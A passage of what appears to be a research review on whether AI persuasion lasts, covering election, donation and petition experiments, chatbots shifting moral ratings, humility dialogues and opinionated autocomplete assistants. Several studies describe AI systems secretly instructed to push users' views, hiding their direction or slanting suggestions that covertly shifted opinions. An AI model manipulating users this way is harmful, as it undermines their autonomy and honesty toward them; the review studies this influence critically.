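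They chose the method because it is more sensitive than comparing the groups at follow-up. In their simulations, it detected a lasting effect in 85% of the scenarios, and the group comparison detected one in 41%. But in the simulated data the conversation caused all of the immediate change, so the simulations don't measure how much error the method would introduce if some of that change had other causes.

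Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids the problem. At follow-up, the gap in candidate preference between them was 26% of its original size. This is close to the other estimate, but a gap this small could be due to chance.

The results for voting intentions are harder to interpret. Immediately after the conversation, the case for Harris had raised the share of people intending to vote for her by 3.1 percentage points relative to the case for Trump. More than a month later, the difference was 3.0 points. The corresponding difference in intentions to vote for Trump fell from 2.2 points to almost exactly zero. The experiment was probably too small to track differences of two or three points over time, which would explain why one effect seemed to last and the other to vanish after the same conversations. The experiment provides some evidence that AI can change voters' preferences for more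 than a month, but the size of the lasting effect is very uncertain.

### When persuasion leads to action

Campaigners and charities usually want people to do something, such as vote or give money. In the donation experiment, participants talked about Save the Children with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from AppcoUK, a firm that had fundraised for the charity for years. Others had a neutral chat. All participants could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Donations are somewhat better evidence of real persuasion than ratings are, because participants who only wanted to please someone had to give up money to do so.

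About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave from the new bonus. The experiment can't establish that changes in behaviour fade faster than changes in attitude. If the AI's effect on donations had faded as much as its effect on attitudes, it would have fallen from about 21 pence to 3 pence, which the follow-up could easily have missed. Even the immediate estimate, which used the full sample, had a margin of error of nearly 5 pence.

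Asking for a second donation is also a demanding test of whether persuasion lasted, because a participant who still thinks more highly of the charity might feel that she has already done her share. A change in someone's views can also have lasting effects after it fades. Save the Children keeps the first donation, and an election result stands even if some voters later return to their original preferences.

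*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found no evidence that an AI that changes attitudes more also leads to more action. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, AI models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required a name and an email address on a separate website. Participants decided immediately after the conversation, so the experiments measured only immediate effects.

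Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. It also increased support for the petitions, but the versions that increased support most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18.

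These correlations are less conclusive than they look. With only 15 combinations, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight strategies the range is wider still. All eight strategies also had similar effects on signing, between 16.2 and 23.7 percentage points, which leaves little variation to correlate with attitudes. The correlations also compare versions of the AI rather than individual people, so they don't show that people who came to support a petition were no more likely to sign it.

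The direct comparisons between strategies are stronger evidence. Instructing the AI to provide information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes in the second experiment, but it produced the fewest signatures. A combined strategy, which let the AI choose among all the others, produced the most. In both experiments, the versions of the AI that people felt they had learned more from also changed attitudes more, but they didn't produce more signatures.

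One explanation is that the people whose attitudes change are different from the people who are prompted to act. Hackenburg and colleagues found that attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the effect on signing was concentrated among those who did. Existing supporters may need encouragement to act more than another reason to agree. Similarly, in the US election experiment, Lin and colleagues found that the AI mainly changed the preferences of people who had favoured the opposing candidate, while it made supporters of the candidate it argued for more likely to say they would vote.

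A follow-up survey of attitudes may miss much of a conversation's effect. An AI could persuade someone who already supported nuclear disarmament to sign a petition without changing her attitude, and a survey months later would correctly show no change. Signing also meant agreeing to receive emails from the campaign, which might keep her involved long after the conversation. To find out how long such effects last, researchers would need to record what people do later as well as what they think.

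### How much depends on the number of conversations

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* also concludes from the fading of the effects it measured that AI's influence in the real world may depend on how often people talk with it. This is plausible, and frequent conversations could increase that influence in two ways.

The lasting effects of repeated conversations might add up. If each of ten conversations on an issue added a lasting 1.9 points, the total shift would be 19 points. Alternatively, each conversation might only restore an effect that was fading. A person who heard the same case every month would then stay closer to the AI's position while the conversations continued, and drift back after they stopped. Either pattern could affect how someone votes.

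The experiments don't show which is more realistic. Most participants took part several times, but within each experiment they discussed a different issue each time. A second conversation on the same issue might be much less persuasive, because the person would already know the best arguments. It might also be more persuasive if it answered the objections that had weakened the first. The researchers say future work should test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects, so their point about frequency is best read as a hypothesis.

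How often these conversations happen also depends on whether people are willing to have them. The participants were paid, and outside a survey, few people may choose to spend 14 minutes being persuaded about a policy. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that getting people to engage at all is a bigger obstacle to AI-driven political action than finding the right strategy.

In the long follow-up, the average effect on policy attitudes was nearly seven times as large just after the conversation as it was months later. A campaign that needs support on a particular day might therefore gain more from one conversation shortly beforehand than from several the previous year.

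## Changes in moral judgements and habits of thought

An AI that persuades someone about one policy may change nothing else about her, but if it changes one of her values, such as how much she cares about fairness, her opinions could shift on many issues it never mentioned. Changing a habit of thought, such as her readiness to admit a mistake, could affect similarly many opinions because it shapes how she responds to any new evidence. Two experiments from 2026 report changes of these kinds that were still present two weeks after a single session, though it is less clear exactly what had changed.

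### A chatbot that argued about right and wrong

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* studied 53 young adults recruited through the University of Hong Kong. Each participant read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a judge taking on a criminal case although he is friends with the defendant. For each one, they rated how immoral the act was from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely), spoke with a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the act again. The conversation was about the act itself for four of the descriptions and about a neutral topic, such as cats and dogs, for the other four, so each person provided their own comparison.

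The participant's first rating determined which way the chatbot argued. If the rating was above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency, for example by pointing to the pressure the person was under or the chance of undoing the harm. If it was below 5, the chatbot argued for strictness and drew attention to foreseeable harm or the duties of the person's role. If it was exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random. It was instructed never to reveal which way it was pushing.

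Between 14 and 16 days later, 47 participants rated the acts again. All 47 had heard arguments for leniency on at least one act, but only 26 had also rated an act low enough to hear arguments for strictness.

| Mean immorality rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat (the same 47) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |
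| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chat (the same 26) | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The researchers conclude that the chatbot moved judgements in both directions and that its effect grew over the two weeks. By their own tests, however, the changes between the second and third ratings could easily be due to chance. They also suggest that AI's influence on people may last longer than that of other humans, because an earlier experiment found that conformity to other people's opinions faded within three days. The Hong Kong experiment can't test that comparison because it included no human persuaders.

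### Splitting the comparison group by starting score

The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, which is how extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. Regression to the mean could therefore produce the pattern in the table without any persuasion. The averages for the neutral chats don't rule this out, because they combine high ratings that would drift down with low ratings that would drift up.

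The main measure of persuasion has the same weakness. For acts the chatbot discussed, it counts movement in the chatbot's direction as positive. For the other acts, it counts rises as positive and falls as negative. Someone whose ratings of two acts drifted from 8 to 7 and from 3 to 4 for no reason would score 0.23 if the chatbot had argued for those changes and 0.10 if it hadn't discussed the acts. The reported averages at two weeks were 0.16 for discussed acts and 0.03 for the others.

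The researchers addressed regression to the mean in a supplementary analysis. They split the acts that people had rated before and after a neutral chat into those with a starting rating above 5 and those with one below 5. They could then compare each set of ratings from the persuasive chats with neutral-chat ratings that started on the same side of the scale.

Next, they compared how the ratings changed during the session. Ratings of the acts that the chatbot had discussed moved in the intended direction, while ratings of the matched neutral acts did not. The difference was statistically significant for both leniency (p = 0.045) and strictness (p = 0.008). This is fairly good evidence that the immediate effect was more than regression to the mean, but it doesn't show that persuasion caused all of it, because only the persuasive conversations made people think about the act for five minutes.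 A conversation about the act with no persuasive aim would have separated the effect of persuasion from the effect of thinking about the act.

Finally, they compared how the ratings changed between the end of the session and the follow-up. Ratings fell for the neutral acts with high starting ratings (p = 0.005), as regression to the mean would predict, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed roughly the same. These two trends differed significantly (p = 0.033). Ratings rose slightly for the neutral acts with low starting ratings, but in that comparison the trends did not differ significantly (p = 0.12).

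The researchers interpret this last step as showing that persuasion lasted independently of regression, but it seems to show that the push towards leniency partly faded. If the neutral ratings fell towards the persuaded ratings while the persuaded ratings did not change, then the effect E(t), which is the gap between them, shrank, and the result at p = 0.033 is evidence of that. Some of the effect may well have remained. Measuring how much would require comparing persuaded and matched neutral ratings from the first rating to the follow-up, and the researchers report no such test.

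The results for strictness depend on very few people, because only participants who had given low ratings to both kinds of act could contribute. The immediate test has 22 error degrees of freedom (the independent pieces of information available for estimating noise) and the follow-up test has 18, which in an experiment like this correspond to about 23 and 19 participants. With so few people, we can't tell from a p-value of 0.12 whether the gap held steady or shrank. The rise from 3.19 to 4.67 is the largest in the experiment, but it is also the one that a few unusual participants could most easily have produced.

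### Does a changed rating mean a changed value?

Even if a larger experiment confirmed the whole effect, the participants might have changed their view of the case and not their values. The chatbot's instructions were largely about the case, including the person's motives, what he knew, and whether anyone could repair the harm. A participant may rate the judge less harshly because she decides that he had no colleague who could take over, while caring about impartial courts as much as before.

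The experiment also shifted 26 people's moral judgements in two opposite directions at once. The researchers regard this as a strength, because a general change of mood would not easily explain opposite shifts in the same people. But someone who has become harsher about a rude student and gentler about a biased judge hasn't obviously acquired a new value.

Participants also rated how much punishment each person deserved, and the chatbot had no detectable overall effect on these ratings after two weeks (p = 0.62). The researchers say that they had instructed the chatbot to shift only the immorality ratings, and that punishment is a separate response that people base on earlier moral judgements. This is reasonable, but it fits a change in a specific opinion better than a change in a value, because a change in a value should also affect answers that the chatbot wasn't trying to shift.

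The eight acts came from a standard set of vignettes, each about an act that violates a particular moral concern, such as loyalty or fairness. Researchers usually measure values by looking for a pattern across many answers. In *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women*, for instance, participants rated three acts for each concern, so that no score depended on a single case. In the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, described in *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self*, people report directly how relevant general considerations, such as whether someone acted unfairly, are to their judgements of right and wrong.

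A better test would use these tools. If a chatbot has weakened a person's commitment to fairness, she should also rate unfair acts it never discussed less harshly and say that fairness matters less to her. The Hong Kong researchers didn't look for either change. They found lasting differences in ratings of particular acts, so the word "values" in their title is too broad.

### Becoming humbler, or describing oneself as humbler

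*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* describes an attempt to change a disposition directly. The 400 American participants first rated their agreement with six statements about themselves, such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong", from 1 to 7. Half then spent 12 minutes discussing intellectual humility with GPT-4.1, which asked them to explain the idea in their own words, apply it to given situations, and then come up with their own examples. The other half chatted for just as long about healthcare, firefighters, or cats and dogs.

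The humility group's average rose by 0.26 points on a seven-point scale and the comparison group's by 0.07, so the immediate effect was about 0.19 points. The researchers report this as a Hedges' g (a standardised effect size) of 0.46, which they call moderate. The reported figures imply that they divided the effect by the spread in how much people's scores changed, about 0.4 points. Dividing by the spread in starting scores, 0.76 points, would give about 0.25, so the effect is small compared with the ordinary differences between people.

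After 14 days the gap between the groups was again 0.19 points (g = 0.41), because both groups' scores had dropped by about 0.12 points since the end of the conversation. The humility group kept only 0.14 of the 0.26 points it had gained, and the comparison group ended slightly below where it began. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the effect runs from a loss of 0.09 points to a gain of 0.09, so about half of the effect could have disappeared without the decay being detectable.

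The harder problem is that participants rated themselves. GPT-4.1 was instructed to teach awareness of the limits of one's knowledge, openness to opposing views, and willingness to revise beliefs, and the questionnaire asks about these same qualities. A participant's score might rise because she became humbler, or because she learned which answers a humble person gives, which she could easily remember for two weeks. A real change could also lower her score, because someone who starts to pay attention to how she argues may notice that she hardly ever reconsiders anything.

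Other researchers have had similar doubts about such questionnaires. Westbrook (2021), in *The Validity of the General Intellectual Humility Scale*, is concerned that people who lack humility may not know it. *Intellectual humility and the learning sciences* suggests that an arrogant person may be more likely than a humble one to give himself a perfect score. There is some evidence that people are also poor at rating a related skill, judging how well they are doing on a task. Double (2025), in *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, found that people who rated themselves better at this tended to be worse at it on many of the measures taken while they worked.

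The evidence is mixed. *Intellectual humility is associated with greater misinformation discernment and metacognitive insight* (Prike, Holloway and Ecker, 2024) reports that humbler people were better at recognising misinformation and had more insight into their own judgements. The trial's researchers make a similar case for their questionnaire, noting that people who score higher on it also seek out more information and evaluate arguments differently. They add that behaviour would also be hard to interpret, since a person who stays polite in a disagreement may be humble or may only dislike conflict.

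These correlations show that the questionnaire can distinguish between people, but not that raising someone's score changes their behaviour. People who say they exercise often are probably fitter than those who don't, but a conversation that led people to report more exercise would not make them fit. A follow-up could give both groups good and bad evidence against something they believe, and record whether the humility group was more willing to revise its view in response to the good evidence. So far, the trial shows only a small change in how people describe themselves, which lasted at least two weeks.

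### How much moral choices vary when nobody is trying to change them

People's moral answers also vary from day to day with no AI involved. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured this by asking people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, including the years of life they would gain, how many dependent children they had, and their past violent crimes. Participants made 60 choices per session in up to five sessions, about two days apart on average. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, with the patients and their features reordered each time.

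For each repeated choice, the researchers measured instability, which is how often a person departed from their own more frequent answer. Among the 404 people who gave valid responses in at least three sessions, average instability ranged from 6% to 20%, depending on the choice. Someone who picks the first patient eight times out of ten has an instability of 20%, and two of their answers picked at random will differ about a third of the time. Variability in the population may be higher, because more than 1,400 people started the study, and those who kept coming back and passed the attention checks were probably more careful than the rest.

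*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, reported similar results. In its two small studies, people departed from their usual answer in 10 to 18% of controversial decisions about who should get a kidney, but were about 99% consistent when one patient had an obviously better claim. People can have values and still be inconsistent in this way, because someone who thinks two patients are almost equally deserving may choose either one on a given day even though their values haven't changed.

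Moral ratings are also unstable. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) presented 288 people with six dilemmas, asked them to rate whether someone should sacrifice one life to save five, and asked again about a week later. Participants changed 49% of their ratings, by an average of 1.9 points on a seven-point scale, and 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint. In a third round, participants who had already changed a rating were more likely than others to change it again, although one would expect the new ratings to last if people had changed their minds for good reasons. People who said that reflection or discussion had changed their minds accounted for only about a sixth of the changes.

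### What would count as a change of values

Many people judge the same act differently two weeks later even if they haven't talked with an AI, so one changed answer is very weak evidence that an AI changed someone's judgement, let alone their values. A randomised comparison can still detect an average effect, but so much fluctuation makes small effects hard to detect. In the Hong Kong experiment, the ratings that the chatbot had argued should be lower were 0.67 points lower at follow-up on a nine-point scale. Individual ratings often move by much more than that on their own.

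Noise can also hide a real change, so if a study of a few dozen people finds no lasting difference, the AI may still have changed their values.

The kidney study offers a better method. Besides counting reversals, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session to estimate how much weight that person gave to each feature of the patients. Such a weight is closer to a value than any single choice is, because it summarises dozens of decisions. Researchers could estimate people's weights over several sessions, have an AI argue that, say, past crimes should not count against a patient, and estimate the weights again weeks later from pairs of patients the AI never mentioned. If past crimes then counted for less than they did in a group that had discussed something else, researchers could reasonably conclude that the AI had changed what people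 value in these decisions.

The comparison group would be essential because the weights also shift without persuasion. The longer the gap between two sessions, the less a person's two models agreed, although the trend was weak (a correlation of −0.12). Of the 404 participants, 153 had relatively unstable answers and models, and the importance they gave to different features changed considerably over the sessions. The drift may be larger over years. *When Friends' and Society's Expectations Collide*, which followed students through four years of college, found correlations of only about 0.5 between their moral decision-making at the start and at the end.

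Even if researchers found a reliable shift in the weights, they wouldn't know what kind of change it was. Some participants in the kidney study relied increasingly on the one feature that mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they really thought, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second. Because they think the two can't be distinguished from a record of choices alone, they recommend also asking people for their reasons. After a conversation with a persuasive AI, those reasons might partly be the AI's own arguments, so researchers would also need to check whether people could defend them against objections the AI had not raised.

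## Writing assistants that suggest opinions

A writing assistant can influence people by suggesting how to continue a sentence as they type, without discussing the subject with them. They are trying to say what they already think, and they can accept a suggestion, ignore it or type something else. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) quotes Mor Naaman, an information scientist who has studied such tools at Cornell, as saying that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

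### The first experiment

Evidence that writing assistants that suggest opinions can change people's attitudes goes back to *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023). They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences in reply to a Reddit-style post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3, which suggested a continuation about 1.5 seconds after they paused. They could accept it word by word with the tab key.

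The researchers made each assistant favour one side by giving the model a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good for society, or why it is bad. They repeated the instruction just before the participant's most recent sentence, because the model otherwise tended to go along with whatever the participant was arguing. Raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the assistants suggested supported the intended side.

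The experiment's two main outcomes were the opinions expressed in the posts and the participants' answers to a survey. A separate group of 500 judges labelled each sentence of the posts as saying that social media is good, bad, both or neither. The survey included a question on whether social media is good for society overall.

Each assistant moved the average post about 0.29 towards the opinion it suggested, on a scale from −1 (social media is bad for society) to 1 (good). This is half a standard deviation (d = 0.5). The effect on the writers' own attitudes was less than half as large, with d = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. Of the participants who wrote with the favourable assistant, 45% said afterwards that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

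### Why the text and the attitude can come apart

A post can change simply because its writer accepts a suggested sentence as good enough. In the 2023 experiment, the assistants had nearly twice as much effect on the posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds as on those of people who took four to six minutes (0.38 versus 0.20). Haste may not explain all of this difference, since participants chose how long to take and those with firmer opinions may have taken longer. But few participants left the writing to the assistant. They wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant.

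AI can also change a text in a direction nobody intended. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people wrote about whether money buys happiness, and those who relied heavily on a language model were 69% more likely to write an essay that took neither side. The researchers conclude that such essays fail to convey what their writers think. That is plausible, but some writers may have become less sure of their view, and the essays alone can't rule that out.

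A text that misstates its writer's opinion still matters to the people who read it. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) is about how AI help alters the way others perceive a writer and her views. This distortion would last as long as the text does, even if the writer's attitude never changed. Only the survey is relevant to lasting changes in the writer herself.

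One weakness of that survey is that it did not measure participants' opinions before the task. Jakesch and colleagues left this out because people who have just stated a view may feel committed to it. Instead, they asked participants at the end what they had thought before the task, and found that the assistants had an effect of 0.14 standard deviations even on these recollections. Participants may have misremembered their old views as closer to their new ones. Or the groups may have differed slightly by chance from the start, in which case the assistants caused only part of the measured difference in attitudes.

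### Five more issues, and a measurement beforehand

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues, including Jakesch, 2026) reports two further experiments, the second of which addressed this. The details below come from Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026) and from *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, a Neuroscience News article that reprints the abstract.

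| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,485 | 1,097 |
| Language model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Issues | Standardised testing in education | Death penalty, genetically modified organisms, voting rights for felons, fracking |
| Side the suggestions favoured | In favour of testing | Liberal on the first two issues, conservative on the other two |
| Attitude measured before writing | No | Yes, weeks earlier |
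| Additional groups | Some read a list of the AI's arguments and wrote without the assistant | Some received a warning about the bias before or after writing |

In the first experiment, people who wrote with the assistant ended up with attitudes nearly half a point closer to its side, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who wrote alone. In the second, people who used the assistant moved from their earlier attitudes towards its side, while people who wrote alone did not. The suggestions leaned liberal on two issues and conservative on two, so a general drift in one political direction can't explain the result.

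People who read the arguments as a list before writing also changed their views less than those who saw them as suggestions. This comparison at least partly separates the effect of the arguments from the effect of the tool. However, a list is easy to skim, while a suggestion appears as the writer is wondering what to say next.

In the first experiment, about 30% of people with the assistant saw its suggestions but used none of them, and it is less clear whether their attitudes shifted. Dolan reports that they did. But Williams-Ceci told him that attitudes shifted "even including" these participants, and Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* also describes the half-point result as including them. An average that includes them could be substantial even if their attitudes did not change. For example, if 30% of people did not change and the rest shifted by 0.65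 points, the average shift would be about 0.45 points.

Jakesch and colleagues found that people accepted fewer suggestions when their own views opposed the assistant's. People who rejected every suggestion therefore probably disagreed with the assistant more than others did, so it would be striking if their views still shifted toward the assistant's.

### What writers noticed, and what warnings did

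Most participants did not think the suggestions were slanted. Science News reports that about three quarters of participants in the later experiments called them "reasonable and balanced". In the 2023 experiment, 10% of the people whose opinions matched the assistant's noticed an imbalance, compared with 30% of those whose opinions did not. Only 15% of the people who disagreed with the assistant denied that it was knowledgeable.

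Most participants also said that the assistant had not influenced them. In 2023, about 34% of those who already agreed with the assistant thought that it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with about 20% of those who disagreed. Many of the people who denied being influenced may have been right, although researchers often cite such answers as evidence that the influence goes unnoticed. The favourable assistant raised the share who approved of social media by ten percentage points, which could happen even if nine people in ten gave the answer they would have given anyway. To show that the influence goes unnoticed, researchers would need to know whether the people whose opinions changed were also the ones who denied being influenced, which they can't learn by comparing group averages.

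In the second of the later experiments, the researchers warned some participants before the writing task that the suggestions would be biased, and told others immediately after it that they had been. Neither message reduced the shift in participants' opinions. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that this surprised the team, because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation.

A misinformation warning usually gives people something specific to reject, such as a false claim. Here the suggestions were one-sided, and a one-sided case can consist entirely of reasonable points. One suggestion, quoted in Science News, was that the death penalty violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. A reader who knows the source is biased may still find this a good argument, and she can't learn from the warning which arguments the assistant left out.

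The failure of the warnings also makes it less likely that participants were trying to please the researchers. Participants who had just been told that the assistant was biased would presumably think the researchers wanted them to resist it. As a further precaution, the later experiments hid the important question among unrelated ones, and in 2023 only about 14% of participants guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions.

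The warnings may have reduced the assistant's effect on opinions by too little for the study to detect. If the 1,097 participants were split about evenly between writing alone, writing with the assistant, and the two kinds of warning, each group had around 270 people. A comparison between groups of that size could miss a reduction of a fifth or a quarter of the effect, but it should detect a reduction of most of it. Williams-Ceci suggests that warnings might need to appear alongside the suggestions, while people are deciding what to write.

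### How suggested words might change a view

The simplest explanation is that the suggestions contain arguments the writer had not considered. Some people described this in interviews for *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had 19 people write about social media with an opinionated assistant, then played back a recording of each session and asked what the writer had been thinking. One said they would not have thought of misinformation and hate speech without the suggestions. Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong".

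Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new arguments fully explain the effect, partly because the assistant affected posts from the first sentence, whereas arguments should convince people gradually. This is weak evidence about attitudes, because accepting a favourable suggestion makes the opening more favourable whether or not the writer is convinced. The comparison with the list is stronger evidence, since the arguments had less effect when people only read them.

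Even so, the assistant may have made people pay closer attention to the arguments. Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 of the writing sessions from the 2023 experiment and found that suggestions were on the screen for nearly two minutes in an average session of about four minutes. Writers with the assistant took about 31% of their text from it but saved only around 7.5% of their time, which suggests that they spent much of the remaining time reading and judging its suggestions. Several people told the interviewers that a suggestion had interrupted their own thinking, so that they considered whether they agreed with it instead of working out their own view.

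A second explanation is self-persuasion, in which people are convinced by arguments they produce or develop themselves. In the interviews, writers often took a general claim from the assistant and added an example from their own lives. One writer accepted a sentence about social media connecting people around the world, then felt a need to explain why they agreed with it.

The recorded sessions are consistent with this. The odds that a participant wrote about a topic, such as loneliness or bullying, were about four times as high if the assistant had suggested something on it. They were still 1.65 times as high when counting only words that participants had typed themselves. But the assistant was continuing the participant's own sentences, so a person who was already writing about loneliness would have received more suggestions about it. Bhat and colleagues therefore call their work "not strictly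 causal". Writing about a suggested topic also doesn't always mean agreeing with the suggestion, and two of the people interviewed had argued against the assistant's points.

Self-persuasion may involve discomfort. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people who have written something they don't believe feel an unpleasant inconsistency, and because they can't unwrite the text, they change the belief. Older experiments in which people argued against their own opinions give this some support, though later work has cast doubt on the theory's claim that it matters whether they chose freely to do so. The theory seems a poor fit for writing assistants, because people mostly accepted suggestions they agreed with or at least did not object to, which would leave them with little inconsistency to resolve.

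The third explanation is that people infer their opinion from what they have written. Someone without a firm view of fracking might see that her essay is mainly favourable and conclude that she must be in favour. This explanation only holds if she regards the essay as her own, and the interviews suggest that she would. Writers felt in control because they could always delete or edit the suggested text, even when they recognised that the essay had moved away from what they first meant to say.

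If this explanation is right, people who accept more suggestions should change their attitudes more. That pattern wouldn't confirm the explanation, however, because people also accept more suggestions when they already agree with them. And if people who accepted no suggestions really did change their attitudes, then people inferring their attitudes from accepted text can't explain all of the change. Those who accepted none may still have inferred something from sentences of their own that the suggestions inspired.

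Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to distinguish between these mechanisms. Researchers could do so by randomly varying what people can do with a suggestion. One group could read it but not insert it, another could insert it but not add to it, and a third would have to make the point in their own words. If people infer their views from their text, inserting a suggestion should change their views about as much as rephrasing it. If they persuade themselves, rephrasing should change their views more.

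### How long the change lasts

No published experiment with writing assistants appears to have measured people's attitudes again days or weeks after the writing. Jakesch and colleagues left the question to future research and thought the shift they found was "likely transient". AIhub reported in 2023 that the team was looking into how long the effects last. Three years later, Dolan says it is unclear whether they persist over weeks or months. The second of the later experiments measured attitudes weeks before the writing, which improves the measurement of the immediate effect but doesn't show how long it lasts.

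The effect might fade quickly. Half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 is an eighth of its range, about as large as the immediate effect of the conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Most of that effect had disappeared five to ten months later. A writing session is also shorter than those conversations, and the median participant with an assistant in the 2023 experiment accepted only 28 words from it.

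Research on writing without AI gives some reason to expect more. In *Counterattitudinal Advocacy as a Means of Enhancing Instructional Effectiveness* (1996), Miller, Wozniak and colleagues had 71 psychology students write an essay against one of their own misconceptions and read another student's essay against a second one. Three weeks later, the students' agreement with the correct position, on a scale from 1 to 6, averaged 4.46 on topics they had written about, 3.29 on topics they had read about, and 3.79 on comparable topics they had neither written nor read about for the exercise.

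Writing therefore seems to have left an effect of about 0.7 points after three weeks. The researchers did not measure beliefs just after the essay, so we don't know how much of the original effect remained. The students spent up to 30 minutes thinking of as many arguments as they could, whereas an assistant supplies the arguments. If the effort of finding arguments makes the change last, the change could fade sooner when people write with an assistant.

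Expecting an audience may also make a change in attitude last longer. In the four experiments of *Discovery of Reliable Attitude Change Persistence Resulting from a Transmitter Tuning Set*, people who expected to pass a persuasive message on to others kept more of their change in attitude two to five months later than people who did not. Someone writing a post or an email is also preparing to tell others what she thinks. But participants in the experiments read a complete message to pass on, and they didn't write anything with a tool that finished their sentences.

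*Intelligence and opinion change through active participation* (Watts, 1977) comes closer to the design needed to settle the question. Watts assigned 79 people to write an essay from scratch, write one around three supplied points, or read persuasive messages, and measured their opinions immediately and again two weeks later. People with greater verbal ability changed their opinions more than others did after writing from scratch, but less after only reading. Verbal ability made no reliable difference when the points were supplied. Writing with an assistant resembles writing around supplied points, so a modern version of the experiment should check whether the assistant's lasting effects also depend less on the writer's verbal ability.

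In that version, researchers would measure people's attitudes a few weeks beforehand, then randomly assign them to an assistant that favours one side, an assistant that favours the other, or no assistant. To help explain the result, a fourth group would read the same arguments as a list, and a fifth would write an essay using them without an assistant. Everyone would answer the attitude questions just after writing, after two weeks and after about three months, and judges would rate the texts separately. Another group could skip the immediate survey, in case stating an opinion right away helps make it last.

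The main comparison should be between the two opposing assistants. In the 2023 experiment, their effects on attitudes add up to a gap of about 0.41 standard deviations, twice the gap between either one and writing without an assistant. If 40% of that gap remained at follow-up, an experiment would need about 600 people per group at the last survey to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Comparing one assistant with no assistant would take about 2,400 per group. If only 14% remained, even comparing the two opposing assistants would take nearly 5,000 per group. Measuring attitudes in advance would reduce these numbers, perhaps by half, because people's earlier attitudes predict much of the variation in their later ones.

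Getting people to come back should be feasible. Jakesch and colleagues later invited participants from their experiment and its pilot studies to a short paid task that explained the findings, and 1,469 people completed it. Repeating the attitude question at the start of that task would have provided a follow-up measurement at almost no extra cost. Future researchers would have to delay the explanation until after the last survey. The explanation may not undo whatever change remains, since telling people about the bias immediately after they had written didn't.

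## Studies of repeated use over several weeks

Many people talk with the same AI assistant every day, but most of the experiments described so far gave participants a single session on any one subject. With repeated use, small changes could add up. People could also habituate, responding less to the AI each time. Or repeated use could change what people want from AI, such as how much of its company they would like, even if their other views stayed the same.

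A simple model shows how much depends on what survives between conversations. Suppose that each weekly conversation moves a person *a* points towards the AI's position, and that a share *r* of the accumulated shift survives each week. Just after the *n*th conversation, the total shift is

S(n) = a(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = a(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If *a* is 4 points and *r* is 0.4, the shift is 6.5 points after four conversations and can never exceed 6.7. If *r* is 0.9, the shift is 13.8 points after four conversations and could approach 40 with more. A survey on the last day would find a sizeable shift in both cases, but four weeks later about 0.2 points would remain in the first case and 9 in the second. Habituation would make *a* smaller with each conversation, so the total would grow more slowly and might start to fall.

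To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need to randomly assign people to use the AI or join a comparison group, and measure both groups on the same schedule. They also need a final measurement some time after use stops. Without it, they can't distinguish a lasting effect from one that would fade if new sessions didn't renew it.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, planned a trial with all three features. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day either texting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. They surveyed both groups on days 1, 7, 14 and 21, and scheduled another survey for four weeks later.

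### The same topic four weeks running

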